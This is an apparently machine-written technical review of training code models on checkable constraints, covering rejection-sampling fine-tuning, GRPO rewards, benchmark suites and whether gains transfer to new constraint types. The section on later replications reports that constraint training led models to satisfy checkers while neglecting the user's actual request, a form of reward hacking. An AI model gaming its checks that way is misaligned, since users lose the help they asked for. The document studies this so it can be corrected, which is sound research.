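# Training code models on checkable constraints, and whether the gains transfer

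## Coding tasks with checkable constraints, and how models are trained on them

When people ask a large language model for code in ordinary language, they say what the program must do, and often how the code must look or which constructs it may use. For example, they may forbid recursion or outside libraries, require variable names in snake_case, or ask for lines under 80 characters. For years researchers graded these models almost entirely on what the program did, by running the code and comparing its output with the expected output. More recently, several groups have published test suites for constraints on how the code is written as well. A few of them have added training data or a training method, and report large gains from it.

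It is an open question whether those gains come from learning to obey constraints in general or from learning only the kinds of constraint in the training data. Either would raise a model's score on a test suite that uses the same kinds.

### A worked task

Take a small Python problem: write a function `digit_sum(n)` that returns the sum of the decimal digits of a non-negative whole number. The request adds three constraints. The code must not use recursion, it must contain exactly one `while` loop, and no line may run past 60 characters. The problem comes with three functional tests, which run the code and check its output, whatever its style:

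```python
assert digit_sum(0) == 0
assert digit_sum(7) == 7
assert digit_sum(305) == 8
```

None of these can detect a missing `while` loop. For that the grader needs a checker, a program that reads the generated code and returns pass or fail for one constraint. Python's standard `ast` module turns source code into a syntax tree, a nested structure with a node for each function, loop, assignment and so on. Counting the loops in the tree takes a few lines:

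```python
import ast

def check_while_count(code, n):
    tree = ast.parse(code)
    loops = [node for node in ast.walk(tree)
             if isinstance(node, ast.While)]
    return len(loops) == n
```

Suppose a model answers with this:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return sum(int(d) for d in str(n))
```

The function passes all three tests, doesn't call itself and keeps its lines short. It has no `while` loop, though, so `check_while_count(code, 1)` returns `False`. Many programmers would prefer this version, but the request ruled it out. Here is an answer with the opposite fault:

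```python
def digit_sum(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 9:
        total += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return total
```

This function meets every constraint but is wrong. The loop stops before adding the leading digit, so the function returns 0 for 7 and 5 for 305. Changing `n > 9` to `n > 0` fixes it.

A constraint is a requirement on the code beyond giving the right output. "Exactly N `while` loops" is a constraint type, and N = 1 is a parameter that fills in its blank. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, store each constraint type as a sentence with slots, a list of the values each slot may take, and a checker that accepts those values as arguments. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, start from 30 types and estimate that different parameters turn them into hundreds of distinct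 constraints. For example, their line-length type has 79 and 88 characters as recommended values.

The line between constraint and task varies between papers. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) counts as a constraint any explicit developer requirement on how code is written or how it behaves. One of its examples is rounding the final output to two decimal places, which an ordinary functional test could check.

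Checkers can also reject code that meets the constraint. Huang and colleagues print the checker for the constraint type "define a variable named X". It collects names from simple assignments such as `total = 0` but misses names assigned as a pair, as in `total, count = 0, 0`. Code that defines `total` only this way would fail a requirement to define it. A model trained on such a checker's results learns the constraint as the checker applies it.

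### The two scores

Researchers summarise the checkers' verdicts in two ways. The constraint-level score is the share of single constraints that the answers satisfy, and the prompt-level score is the share of tasks on which the answer satisfies every constraint. For N tasks, let s_i be the share of task i's constraints that the answer meets, so that s_i = 1 means a clean answer. Then:

$$\text{constraint-level} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N} \qquad\quad \text{prompt-level} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1}{N}$$

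Suppose a model meets two of three constraints on one task (the one-line `sum` answer above), both constraints on a second, and four of five on a third. Its constraint-level score is the average of 2/3, 1 and 4/5, or 0.82. The usual formula averages within each task first, whereas pooling all ten constraints would give 0.80. The prompt-level score is 1/3, since only the second answer meets all its constraints.

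Papers use different names for these two scores. Zhong and colleagues call them instruction-level and task-level. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses CSR for "completely satisfaction rate", while Gunnu and colleagues use it for "constraint satisfaction rate". Both terms refer to the prompt-level score.

The prompt-level score falls quickly as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it meets all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. With thirteen constraints, the probability is 25%. Results on IFCodeBench, the test suite that Huang and colleagues built, show a similar drop. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model from Alibaba, had a constraint-level score of 80% on tasks with one to three constraints and 83% on tasks with seven or more, but its prompt-level score fell from 68% to 29%.

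Treating constraints as independent only approximates how often a model meets several at once. In Zhong and colleagues' single-turn results, Claude 4 Opus met a single constraint on 88.8% of library-heavy programming tasks. If constraints were independent, it would have met five together on about 55% of tasks, but it did so on 46.8%. GPT-5 did better than independence would predict on programming-contest problems. It met a single constraint on 82.2% of them, which would predict 37% for five together, and it reached 41%.

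Increasing the per-constraint rate from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the five-constraint prompt-level score from 59% to 77%. The same change in the model can therefore be reported as a five-point or an eighteen-point improvement, so a reported training gain is hard to interpret without knowing which score it refers to and how many constraints each task carries.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simpler of the two training routes uses the tests and checkers as a filter:

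1. Assemble coding tasks, each with its constraints, functional tests and checkers.
2. Have a model write answers to them.
3. Run each answer through the tests and the checkers, and discard it if anything fails.
4. Train the model to reproduce the surviving answers, word by word, as in ordinary supervised training.

In the last step the training program adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P(a \mid q, c)$$

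where q is the question, c its constraints and a an answer that survived. Lowering this loss makes the surviving answers more probable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFEvalCode*, took this route to train a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a second term in the loss that also teaches the model to write the tests. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write the questions, the functional tests and the check functions too. That makes the data cheap, but it leaves a gap in the filter: if the model misreads its own question in the same way when it writes the answer and when it writes the tests, the faulty pair passes.

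In the worked task, both answers shown above would be discarded, and the model would train only on the corrected `while` loop. The training data would not record that the `sum` version failed only one constraint, or that the other version had a small bug.

The filter also biases the data towards easy combinations. If an attempt gets everything right with probability p, then n attempts produce at least one usable answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.25, four attempts fail to produce one about a third of the time. Tasks with many constraints drop out more often than tasks with few, unless they get more attempts.

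### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The other route also trains on failed attempts. The model under training writes several attempts at a task, and a program, rather than a human or a learned model, gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so, and the process repeats with the updated model. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), groups compilers, tests and other analysis tools as verifiable rewards because their results are deterministic and don't depend on another model's assessment.

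A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself. A reward of 3 might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually deals with this by training a second network, a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, dispenses with the critic and compares attempts at the same task with one another. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

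$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the training program raise the probability of the words in that attempt, and a negative one makes it lower them.

The reward that Huang and colleagues use shows how tests and checkers enter the same number. Let f be 1 if the code passes its functional tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the share of constraints it meets. The reward is

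$$r = f + c + 2fc$$

so it runs from 0 to 4, and half of the maximum depends on doing both things at once. Four attempts at `digit_sum` might then come out as follows:

| Attempt | Tests | Constraints met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected `while` loop | pass | 3 of 3 | 4 | +1.26 |
| One-line `sum` | pass | 2 of 3 | 3 | +0.63 |
| `while` loop that stops early | fail | 3 of 3 | 1 | −0.63 |
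| Faulty recursion with an overlong comment | fail | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.26 |

The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is √2.5, or about 1.58. The corrected loop therefore gets (4 − 2)/1.58 = 1.26.

The `sum` answer has a positive advantage although it breaks a constraint, because GRPO compares each attempt only with its group's average, and this one scored above it. As the model improves and more attempts earn the full 4, the same answer will fall below the average and training will start to make it less likely. Every word in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so nothing marks `n > 9` as the fault in the third attempt, and training can isolate it only statistically, over many attempts. If all four attempts earn the same reward, whether 0 or 4, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO therefore needs training tasks on which the model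 sometimes succeeds. This is one reason that IFCodeEvolve, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds harder constraint types as the model improves.

The algorithm samples eight attempts per task. It also clips the updates, so it stops pushing a word's probability up once it reaches 1.28 times its old value, or down once it falls to 0.8 times. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

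The design of the reward matters a good deal. An all-or-nothing reward would give the corrected loop 1 and the other three attempts 0, so a near miss would score the same as a hopeless answer. A milder alternative gives credit for meeting constraints only when the code works. Masud and colleagues recommend something close to this for code generation in general, with secondary signals counting only once the tests pass. The worry behind that advice is reasonable, because added constraints can make code less likely to be correct. When Zhong and colleagues added five constraints to contest problems, the share that o4-mini solved fell by 12% relative to the unconstrained problems, a loss they call functional regression.

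Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the reward, and the gated one did worst. They attribute this to early training, when much of the code fails its tests and the reward therefore gives no information about constraints. In the worked example, the gate would give both the third and fourth attempts a reward of zero, although one meets every constraint and the other meets none. The evidence is a set of training curves for two small models, so it hardly settles how best to combine tests and checkers.

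### The test suites

Most of the measurements on code come from six benchmark suites. Five are from sources already mentioned, and the sixth, MultiCodeIF, is from *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025). SWE-IF was originally called Vibe Checker.

| Suite | Source | Size | Languages | Constraint types | Checker | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
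| CodeIF | Yan and colleagues | 1,200 tasks | Java, Python, Go, C++ | 50 | GPT-4 as judge | None |
| MultiCodeIF | *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* | 2,021 tasks | 14 | 27 | Programs for 16 types, a language model for 11 | None |
| IFEvalCode | Yang and colleagues | 810 problems, each in English and Chinese | 8 | No count given | A program for each task | Yes, IFEvalCode-Instruct |
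| CIFE | Gunnu and colleagues | 1,000 tasks | Python | 13 broad categories | GPT-4o-mini as judge | None |
| SWE-IF | Zhong and colleagues | 2,195 tasks | Python | 30 | Programs | None |
| IFCodeBench | Huang and colleagues | 530 problems | Python | 27 to begin with, more added later | Programs | 4,241 problems from the same pipeline |

The checker column matters most. A language model acting as judge can assess properties that no short program can, such as whether code is readable or whether an algorithm runs in O(n log n) time. Its verdicts can also be decent. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three experts on 150 sampled cases and found a correlation of 0.87, against 0.85 among the experts. But a judge is a weaker foundation for training than a program, because its verdicts come from a learned model. CIFE is more circular still, because GPT-4o-mini drafts the constraints,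 helps to validate them and then grades the answers, with humans checking samples.

SWE-IF, by contrast, uses only constraints that a linter rule, a syntax-tree check or a text pattern can decide, which makes its verdicts reliable but limits the range of constraints it can cover. Zhong and colleagues drew most of the constraint types from Ruff, a widely used Python linter (a tool that flags style problems and likely errors) with over 800 rules. They removed any type that Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed more than 90% of the time without solving fewer tasks. They then added five constraints to each problem in two existing benchmarks that came with functional tests, BigCodeBench for library-heavy programming and LiveCodeBench for contest problems.

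IFEvalCode also runs programs, but its check function returns one verdict for all the constraints on a task, so its instruction score is a prompt-level score. Six annotators with computer science degrees wrote the problems and dropped those that half of a panel of strong models could answer, so low scores partly reflect that selection. IFCodeBench also selects for difficulty. A generator kept adding constraints to its problems until a small model failed, and human reviewers then picked the problems they judged most valuable.

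For these reasons, raw scores from different suites are hard to compare, and differences in the number of constraints per task make it harder. CodeIF averages about 13, CIFE averages about 7, and SWE-IF uses at most 5. In CIFE, strong models satisfy over 90% of individual constraints but get everything right on only 39 to 66% of tasks. Most MultiCodeIF tasks have one constraint, and the average success rate falls from 54.5% on those to 18.8% on tasks with several.

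Four of the six suites offer no training set, as the last column of the table shows. Zhong and colleagues propose using their checkers as a reward source, but a checker without tasks and training runs is only part of what is needed. Most of the direct evidence on whether this kind of training works for code therefore comes from two papers, one by Yang and colleagues using rejection-sampling fine-tuning and one by Huang and colleagues using GRPO.

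## What counts as transfer, and what controlled experiments show

Both groups report higher scores after training, but how much those scores mean depends on how different the test is from the training data. Transfer means improvement on constraints, tasks or settings that were absent from training, and a model can show it to different degrees. A model that has practised counting `while` loops in a thousand functions and then counts them correctly in a new one has learned something useful, but it may still ignore a request for short lines.

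### Degrees of transfer

Suppose the training data consist of tasks like `digit_sum` with the constraint "exactly one `while` loop". A test can depart from that in six ways, listed here roughly from the smallest step to the largest:

1. New tasks with the same constraints. The test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, again with exactly one `while` loop.
2. New parameters. Training covered one, two or three loops, and the test requires five.
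3. New wording. "Exactly one `while` loop" becomes "loop with `while` once and only once". The checker stays the same.
4. New constraint types in a known category. Training covered the number of loops, and the test forbids placing one loop inside another. Both constraints concern control flow, the order in which a program runs its steps.
5. A new category. Training covered only control flow, and the test requires variable names in snake_case.
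6. A suite built by others. Tasks, constraints, wording and checkers all come from another team. Its "no recursion" checker might catch two functions that call each other, for example, while the training checker looked only for a function that calls itself.

This order is approximate. Another team's suite may repeat the training constraints almost word for word, which makes it an easier test than a new category would be. Steps of the same kind also differ in size. Going from 88-character lines to 79 takes almost no adjustment, whereas a limit of 30 forces the model to break up most expressions. Template fitting is improvement that doesn't extend beyond the constraint types, wordings or checkers of the training data.

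Some cases are hard to place. Take a model that trained on "no `for` loops" and now faces "no recursion". Both constraints ban a control-flow construct, so this looks like a new type in a known category. But a benchmark designer could store both as a single type, "do not use {construct}", and then recursion would only be a new parameter. The same result would count as weaker transfer because of how someone organised a file. It makes more sense to go by what the model has to do, and here the two constraints can even pull against each other:

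```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return n if n < 10 else n % 10 + digit_sum(n // 10)
```

This function obeys "no `for` loops" by using recursion. Training that rewards such answers could make the model worse at avoiding recursion.

Training on "must" and testing on "must not" reverses the required behaviour but hardly changes the wording, and the checker only has to flip its verdict. Even the template can stay the same, since "exactly N `while` loops" bans them when N = 0. A model that has learned to write a `while` loop whenever the prompt mentions one would do well in training and fail every such test. The reversal is therefore an easy way to detect template fitting, and its score is worth reporting separately.

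### From a higher score to a general skill

After training, a model may score higher on constraint types that were not in its training data. The conclusion that it has learned to obey constraints in general depends on five premises, and each needs its own control.

To count as transfer, a gain in score must be larger than chance would explain. Checking this requires testing the same model before and after training, with identical prompts and settings, and ideally repeating the training several times. The test suite must also be large enough to detect the gain. If a model passes 30% of 300 prompts, the standard error of that score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or about 2.6 points, so a gain of one or two points could easily be chance.

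The tested constraints must also be new. Two teams can give the same checker different names, so someone has to compare the types, wordings and checkers side by side. A stronger control is to train a second time without some of the types and measure how far the score on those types falls.

A general improvement in coding ability could produce the same rise. A model that writes working programs more reliably will do better on any score that combines tests with checkers, and it may also drop clumsy habits such as overlong lines. To control for this, researchers can train the same model on the same tasks for just as long, but reward it only for passing the functional tests.

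Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, ran a comparable control for constraints on ordinary text. They trained two models on 7,500 maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. On IFEval, the most widely used benchmark of text constraints, average success rose by 6.5 points for one model and 7.9 for the other. On IFBench, a newer benchmark with harder constraints, it rose by 3.2 and 1.6 points respectively.

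So a model can gain several points without any constraint training. But Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they started from models with little or no training as assistants, which almost any further training might improve. The models also became more consistent, in both their successes and their failures, rather than able to meet more of the constraints. When they had 32 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeded fell by about 10 and 11 points.

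Cleaner output can raise every constraint score. If a model adds text before and after its code, the grader may fail to extract the program, so every check fails. Training soon teaches the model to print one clean block of code, and its scores rise even on constraint types that were not in its training. One control is to reward the model only for producing code that the grader can extract. Another, which takes less compute, is to rescore the existing answers more leniently. IFEval and IFBench both have a "loose" score for this purpose, which strips the first and last lines and some font markers before checking.

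When the training answers come from a stronger model, the student may simply pick up that model's habits. The control is to train on the same number of the stronger model's answers, unfiltered by the checkers. If the student improves just as much, the checkers contributed nothing. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts mostly avoids this problem, although a stronger model acting as judge can still influence the result.

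### Varying the training constraints one at a time

The experiments that best separate these degrees concern constraints on ordinary text, such as recipes and summaries. None involves code or uses a functional test to check whether the answer is good, but they vary factors that the code papers mostly did not.

Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released IFEval in 2023 with 541 prompts and 25 constraint types, such as a minimum number of words or a list of required keywords. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned to follow those 25 types and few others. They wrote 58 new types for a test, IFBench, and another 29 for training, IFTrain. One IFBench type requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. IFBench's 300 prompts come from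 real chatbot conversations that had never been public, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, scored below 50% on the test.

Their training method, IF-RLVR, attaches one or more constraints to each of roughly 60,000 to 100,000 ordinary prompts. The model writes 16 attempts per prompt, programs check them, and GRPO does the rest. The full version draws on both the IFTrain types and the IFEval types, so only IFBench tests transfer to new types. These are the results for TÜLU-3-8B-DPO, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

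| Suite | Were its types in training? | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Yes | 81.1 | 92.2 | 59% |
| IFBench | No | 25.5 | 44.6 | 26% |

Training removed over half the failures on IFEval, which tests constraint types covered in training, and about a quarter of those on IFBench, which tests other types. Some of that difference must come from IFBench being harder. The IFBench score rose by more points (19, against 11 on IFEval), but the IFEval score had much less room to rise.

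A further experiment kept the 29 IFTrain types fixed and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score changed much less. Training on a type mostly helped with that type, although Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that a larger variety of types also helps with new ones.

They trained a model on parameter values that the test didn't use. For "at most N sentences", for instance, they drew N from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model scored consistently lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better. Widening the range is easy, and it would be just as easy for code, where training could draw line limits from anywhere between 40 and 120 characters instead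 of always using 79 or 88.

Pyatkin and colleagues left one IFEval category at a time out of training and measured the overall IFEval score. The model still reached about 89.65 without either letter-case or format constraints, while leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the score most. The experiment gives little support for transfer between categories, because the model had less to learn about format and letter case in the first place. Before this training, it already met 94% of the format constraints and 83% of the letter-case ones, compared with 69% of the length constraints.

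They also varied the number of constraints per prompt. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, yet models trained with up to five or six did better on both than models trained with up to three. This could be because the practice was harder, or simply because the models learned more from each prompt.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained directly from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which TÜLU 3 8B descends, and had the model reason before answering. It scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, four points below TÜLU on the familiar constraint types and almost ten above it on the new ones. The two runs differ both in their starting point and in whether the model reasons first, so we can't tell which difference helped.

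### How new the new types were

Some IFBench types are less new than the design suggests. One requires a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence, and an IFTrain type requires the same thing in nearly the same words. Another requires copying a span of words identified by their positions, and a similar IFTrain type identifies the span by its character positions. A third requires ten palindromes, while an IFTrain type requires one.

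In a rough comparison of the published lists, about eight of the 58 test types have such a close match in training. If each type is equally common in the test, those eight make up 14% of it, and going from complete failure to complete success on all of them would add only 14 points. The score rose by 19 points, so at least some of the improvement came from types without a close match in training, but probably less than the full 19 points.

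### GRPO against preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of ready-made answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. TÜLU-3-8B-DPO had already had one round of DPO for general quality. Pyatkin and colleagues gave it a second round, using pairs in which one answer met every constraint and the other broke at least one. They also trained the same starting model separately with GRPO, using the same prompts, constraints and checkers.

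GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67, a difference of ten points. On IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference of about four prompts out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. GRPO was clearly better at teaching the constraint types in the training data, but this comparison is not good evidence that it taught anything more general. When both methods started from an earlier version of the model, GRPO led by nine points on IFEval and three on IFBench.

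Both IFBench scores are also far below the 44.6 that the full method reached from the same model. The choice of prompts probably explains part of this gap. Each DPO pair needs an answer that meets every constraint, and such answers were scarce for hard prompts. Among the prompts that the five answering models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five. The comparison therefore used mostly easy prompts, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning would, and the experiment on constraints per prompt suggests that this lowers scores.

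### VerIF, and gains from five types

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *VERIF*. Their training set had 22,000 prompts with an average of six constraints each, from five types: length, keyword, format, content and style. Programs checked the first three, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judged content and style. Training with GRPO on this mixed reward raised the prompt-level IFEval score of TÜLU 3 SFT, a version of TÜLU 3 from before its preference training, from 68.4 to 84.5. Scores improved in most IFEval categories, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow constraints generalises to unseen types.

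These five types are broad categories, however, and each contains many constraint types in the narrower sense of a sentence with blanks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts the checkable constraints in about 5,000 of the same prompts. The most common are required phrases (31%), the number of paragraphs (22%), a set opening for the whole response (18%), forbidden phrases (8%), word counts (7%) and a set opening for a numbered paragraph (4%). IFEval has close counterparts to all of these except the set opening for the whole response. By that count, almost three-quarters of the checkable training constraints resemble constraints in the test. The figure is approximate because the count covers only a sample of the prompts and only the kinds of constraint that the extraction program could recognise.

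That leaves a few IFEval categories that were plausibly new, such as letter case and punctuation. Gains in these would be evidence of transfer. Peng and colleagues report improvement in most categories, but the gains were larger for length, keyword and content constraints, which training covered. The model didn't clearly improve on constraints on how a response starts and ends, and it couldn't improve on language constraints because it already met all of them.

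In one of their side experiments, only the judge's verdicts on content and style counted towards the reward. The IFEval score still rose by almost 8 points, to 76.2, though IFEval consists of constraints that programs can check. Wei and colleagues got a gain of about that size from maths problems alone, in different models. The full VerIF training also raised TÜLU's score on grade-school maths from 78.8 to 83.4 and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, from 7.9 to 22.0. Part of the IFEval gain may therefore have come from a better model overall rather than from transfer across categories, and there's no way to tell how much without a run on the same prompts that ignores the constraints.

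The judge's strength also mattered. Replacing QwQ-32B with a much smaller reasoning model cut the final IFEval score from 84.5 to 77.1. The trained model learns from QwQ's judgments rather than by copying its text, so a stronger model still contributed to the result.

Peng and colleagues report gains of about 7 points on FollowBench and 9 on CFBench, two suites built by others that cover a wide range of constraints and rely largely on language models as judges. When they rewarded only the constraints that programs could check, the CFBench score fell from 63 before training to 59. These findings agree with the IFBench results more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Training on a few broad categories, including judged content, helped on related constraints, but training on program-checked constraints alone didn't transfer to a broader test.

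### Later replications

Three groups reran IF-RLVR or a close variant in 2026. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained TÜLU-3-8B-DPO and two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without a reasoning step. The average IFBench score across these five settings rose from 27.0 to 44.9, very close to the original result.

They then tested the models on three suites built by others, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which rely mostly on language models to grade answers against written criteria. The trained models scored higher than the untrained ones in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Four of those wins were on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to the training constraints. Nine of the 14 came from the two settings with a reasoning step, which is consistent with the reasoning Llama model's higher IFBench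 score.

A model can lose on these suites even when it obeys the new constraints, because the graders also consider whether an answer does what the user wanted. IF-RLVR can push a model to satisfy the checkers while neglecting the actual request. Yoon and colleagues changed the reward to discourage this and kept the same prompts and constraints. The models then won 40 of the 45 comparisons, although their average IFBench score rose only to 34.6. The amount of transfer therefore depends heavily on the rest of the reward, not just on the training constraints.

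Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, compared two training sets on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was IFTrain. The other, LIFT-Train, contains document-writing tasks in which each constraint applies to a particular section, and it comes from the same generator as their own test suite, LIFT-Bench. Scores are out of 100:

| Test suite | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
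|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train added 40 points on LIFT-Bench, which comes from the same generator, and about one point or less on each of the other suites. The LIFT-Bench result alone would suggest a very large improvement in following instructions. IFTrain added 16 points on IFBench and 5 on IFEval, but did little elsewhere. Pyatkin and colleagues had called IFBench out-of-domain, but Goldstein and colleagues expected the gain there because, in their view, IFTrain "was designed to mimic" the constraints of both benchmarks.

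Transfer was much stronger when the training and test constraints were more alike. Goldstein and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, only on constraints that apply to one section, and tested it on constraints that apply to a whole document. Its score rose from 60 to 80, about two-thirds of the gain from training on both kinds. When they swapped the training and test constraints, the model made about half the gain from training on both.

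Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence that a skill can carry over to a different task. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the IFTrain types and then gave it maths problems with constraints on how to write the answer. The share of responses that met the constraints rose from 25% to 43%, and the share that were also correct rose from 9% to 15%. The model trained only on maths still met the constraints 25% of the time, so general improvement can't explain the rise here. The constraints resembled those of IFEval, which has close equivalents of some IFTrain types, such as including a given keyword, so the model was applying partly familiar constraints to unfamiliar tasks.

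### What this predicts for code

If code behaves like text, training should raise scores by tens of points on a test suite from the same generator as the training data, but that gain alone would be very weak evidence about other suites. Scores on constraint types outside the training data should also rise, though by less. That rise should be larger if training covers many types, wide parameter ranges and several constraints per task. On another team's suite, the gain could be close to zero, especially if the suite shares few constraint types with the training data.

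There are good reasons to doubt the prediction, and some suggest that code may do better. The programs in IF-RLVR never checked whether an answer was useful, which probably explains many of the losses on outside suites. A reward for code can include functional tests, as the one from Huang and colleagues does, so a model gains less by neglecting the task. Code constraints may also have more in common than text constraints such as starting every word with the next letter of the alphabet and writing ten palindromes. A ban on `for` loops and a limit on the number of functions both refer to parts of the same syntax tree, so a model that knows the language well may not need separate practice for each.

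Other differences make transfer to new constraints harder. A constraint on code can change which algorithm works. For example, a function that visits every folder on a disk is easy to write with recursion, but if recursion is banned, the programmer has to keep a list of the folders still to visit. A model that can't write this second version will fail the constraint even if it reliably follows other constraints, and training it to limit line length won't help.

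The text experiments also don't test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the method Yang and colleagues used. Nearly all of them use GRPO, as Huang and colleagues do for code. The closest comparison to rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the DPO run. There, too, the model learned from ready-made answers that had passed every check, but it also saw failed answers alongside them, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards.

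## The IFEvalCode training set and its reported gains

Yang and colleagues built a training set, IFEvalCode-Instruct, to go with their test suite, and used it to train a model called ControlledCoder. They report that training raised the model's prompt-level English adherence score from 20.7% to 34.2%, a gain of 13.5 points. But the eight per-language scores behind the 34.2% figure average only 28.6%, which would reduce the gain to 7.9 points. The share of answers that passed the functional tests also rose, by enough that whether the model seems to have learned anything specific to constraints depends on which figure is used.

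### Forward and backward generation

Forward generation, one half of Yang and colleagues' method, starts from the constraints. They collect documents about code from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and draw constraint types from a fixed pool. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then writes a question that is inspired by a document and includes those constraints.

Suppose the document is a blog post about counting words in a log file, and the pool supplies "do not import any module" and "at most N lines in the function body", with N = 5. The model might produce this question:

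> Write `most_common(words)`, which returns the word that occurs most often in a non-empty list. If several words tie, return the one that appears first. Do not import any module, and use at most five lines in the function body.

Many Python programmers would reach for `Counter` from the standard library here, which the ban on imports rules out. This answer would do:

```python
def most_common(words):
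    counts = {}
    for word in words:
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

Backward generation reverses the order. The model first writes a question and an answer, without any constraints from the pool. It then lists constraints that its code already meets, and these become part of the question. Take a function that checks whether a string reads the same in both directions, ignoring case:

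```python
def is_palindrome(text):
    lowered = text.lower()
    return lowered == lowered[::-1]
```

The model might describe this code as reversing the string with a slice, using no loops and creating only one new variable. The new question includes these three properties as requirements, and the old code becomes its answer.

The backward route can widen the range of constraints because nobody has to think of them in advance. Forward data would include "Reverse the string with a slice" only if the pool contained that type of constraint. The backward route also wastes fewer attempts, because it can attach six constraints to code that already exists, while a forward question with six constraints may never get a usable answer. Being able to attach more constraints could matter, since models in Pyatkin and colleagues' text experiments did better after training with more constraints per prompt.

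However, many of these constraints will be easy. A slice is the usual way to reverse a string in Python, so a model that skipped the added sentences would often write the same function, and the example would teach it very little about reading constraints. "Use no loops" is even worse, because any short function leaves out most of the language and would satisfy an almost endless list of such constraints.

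A backward example can teach more when its code is unusual. Suppose the model had instead compared characters from both ends with a `while` loop. The constraints taken from that code would describe a less common solution, which a model could reproduce reliably only by following them. One could filter for this by having a model answer each question several times without its constraints, then dropping any constraint that those answers nearly always meet. Zhong and colleagues did something similar when they removed constraint types that a strong model almost always obeyed. The filter that Yang and colleagues describe checks only whether the code passes.

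### The filter and the joint loss

An example enters the training set if its code passes both the functional tests and the check function, which checks only whether the code meets the constraints, not whether it works.

In forward generation, this filter removes answers that violate a constraint. In backward generation, the model writes the code first, so a failed check usually means that the model's description of its own code is wrong, for example because it lists one new variable where there are two.

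The model then trains on the surviving examples in all eight languages at once, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} \mathbb{E}_k\left[\log P(a \mid q, c)\right] - \sum_{k=1}^{8} \mathbb{E}_k\left[\log P(u, v \mid q, c)\right]$$

Here k is the programming language and 𝔼ₖ is the average over the examples in that language. As before, q is the question, c its constraints and a the answer. The functional tests are u and the check function is v. The first term is ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The second trains the model to write the tests and the check function from the question alone.

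The second term plausibly helps. Writing a check for "at most five lines" requires deciding whether blank lines and comments count, and writing the code requires the same decision. But Yang and colleagues report no run without this term, so its contribution is unknown.

### Training a model on its own output

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes the data it is trained on, which seems to rule out copying from a stronger model as an explanation for the gain. This also limits the training, because an answer gets into the data only if the model wrote it at least once. Training therefore mostly makes the model do more often what it could already do sometimes. After the first round, the fine-tuned model can write new data for the next one.

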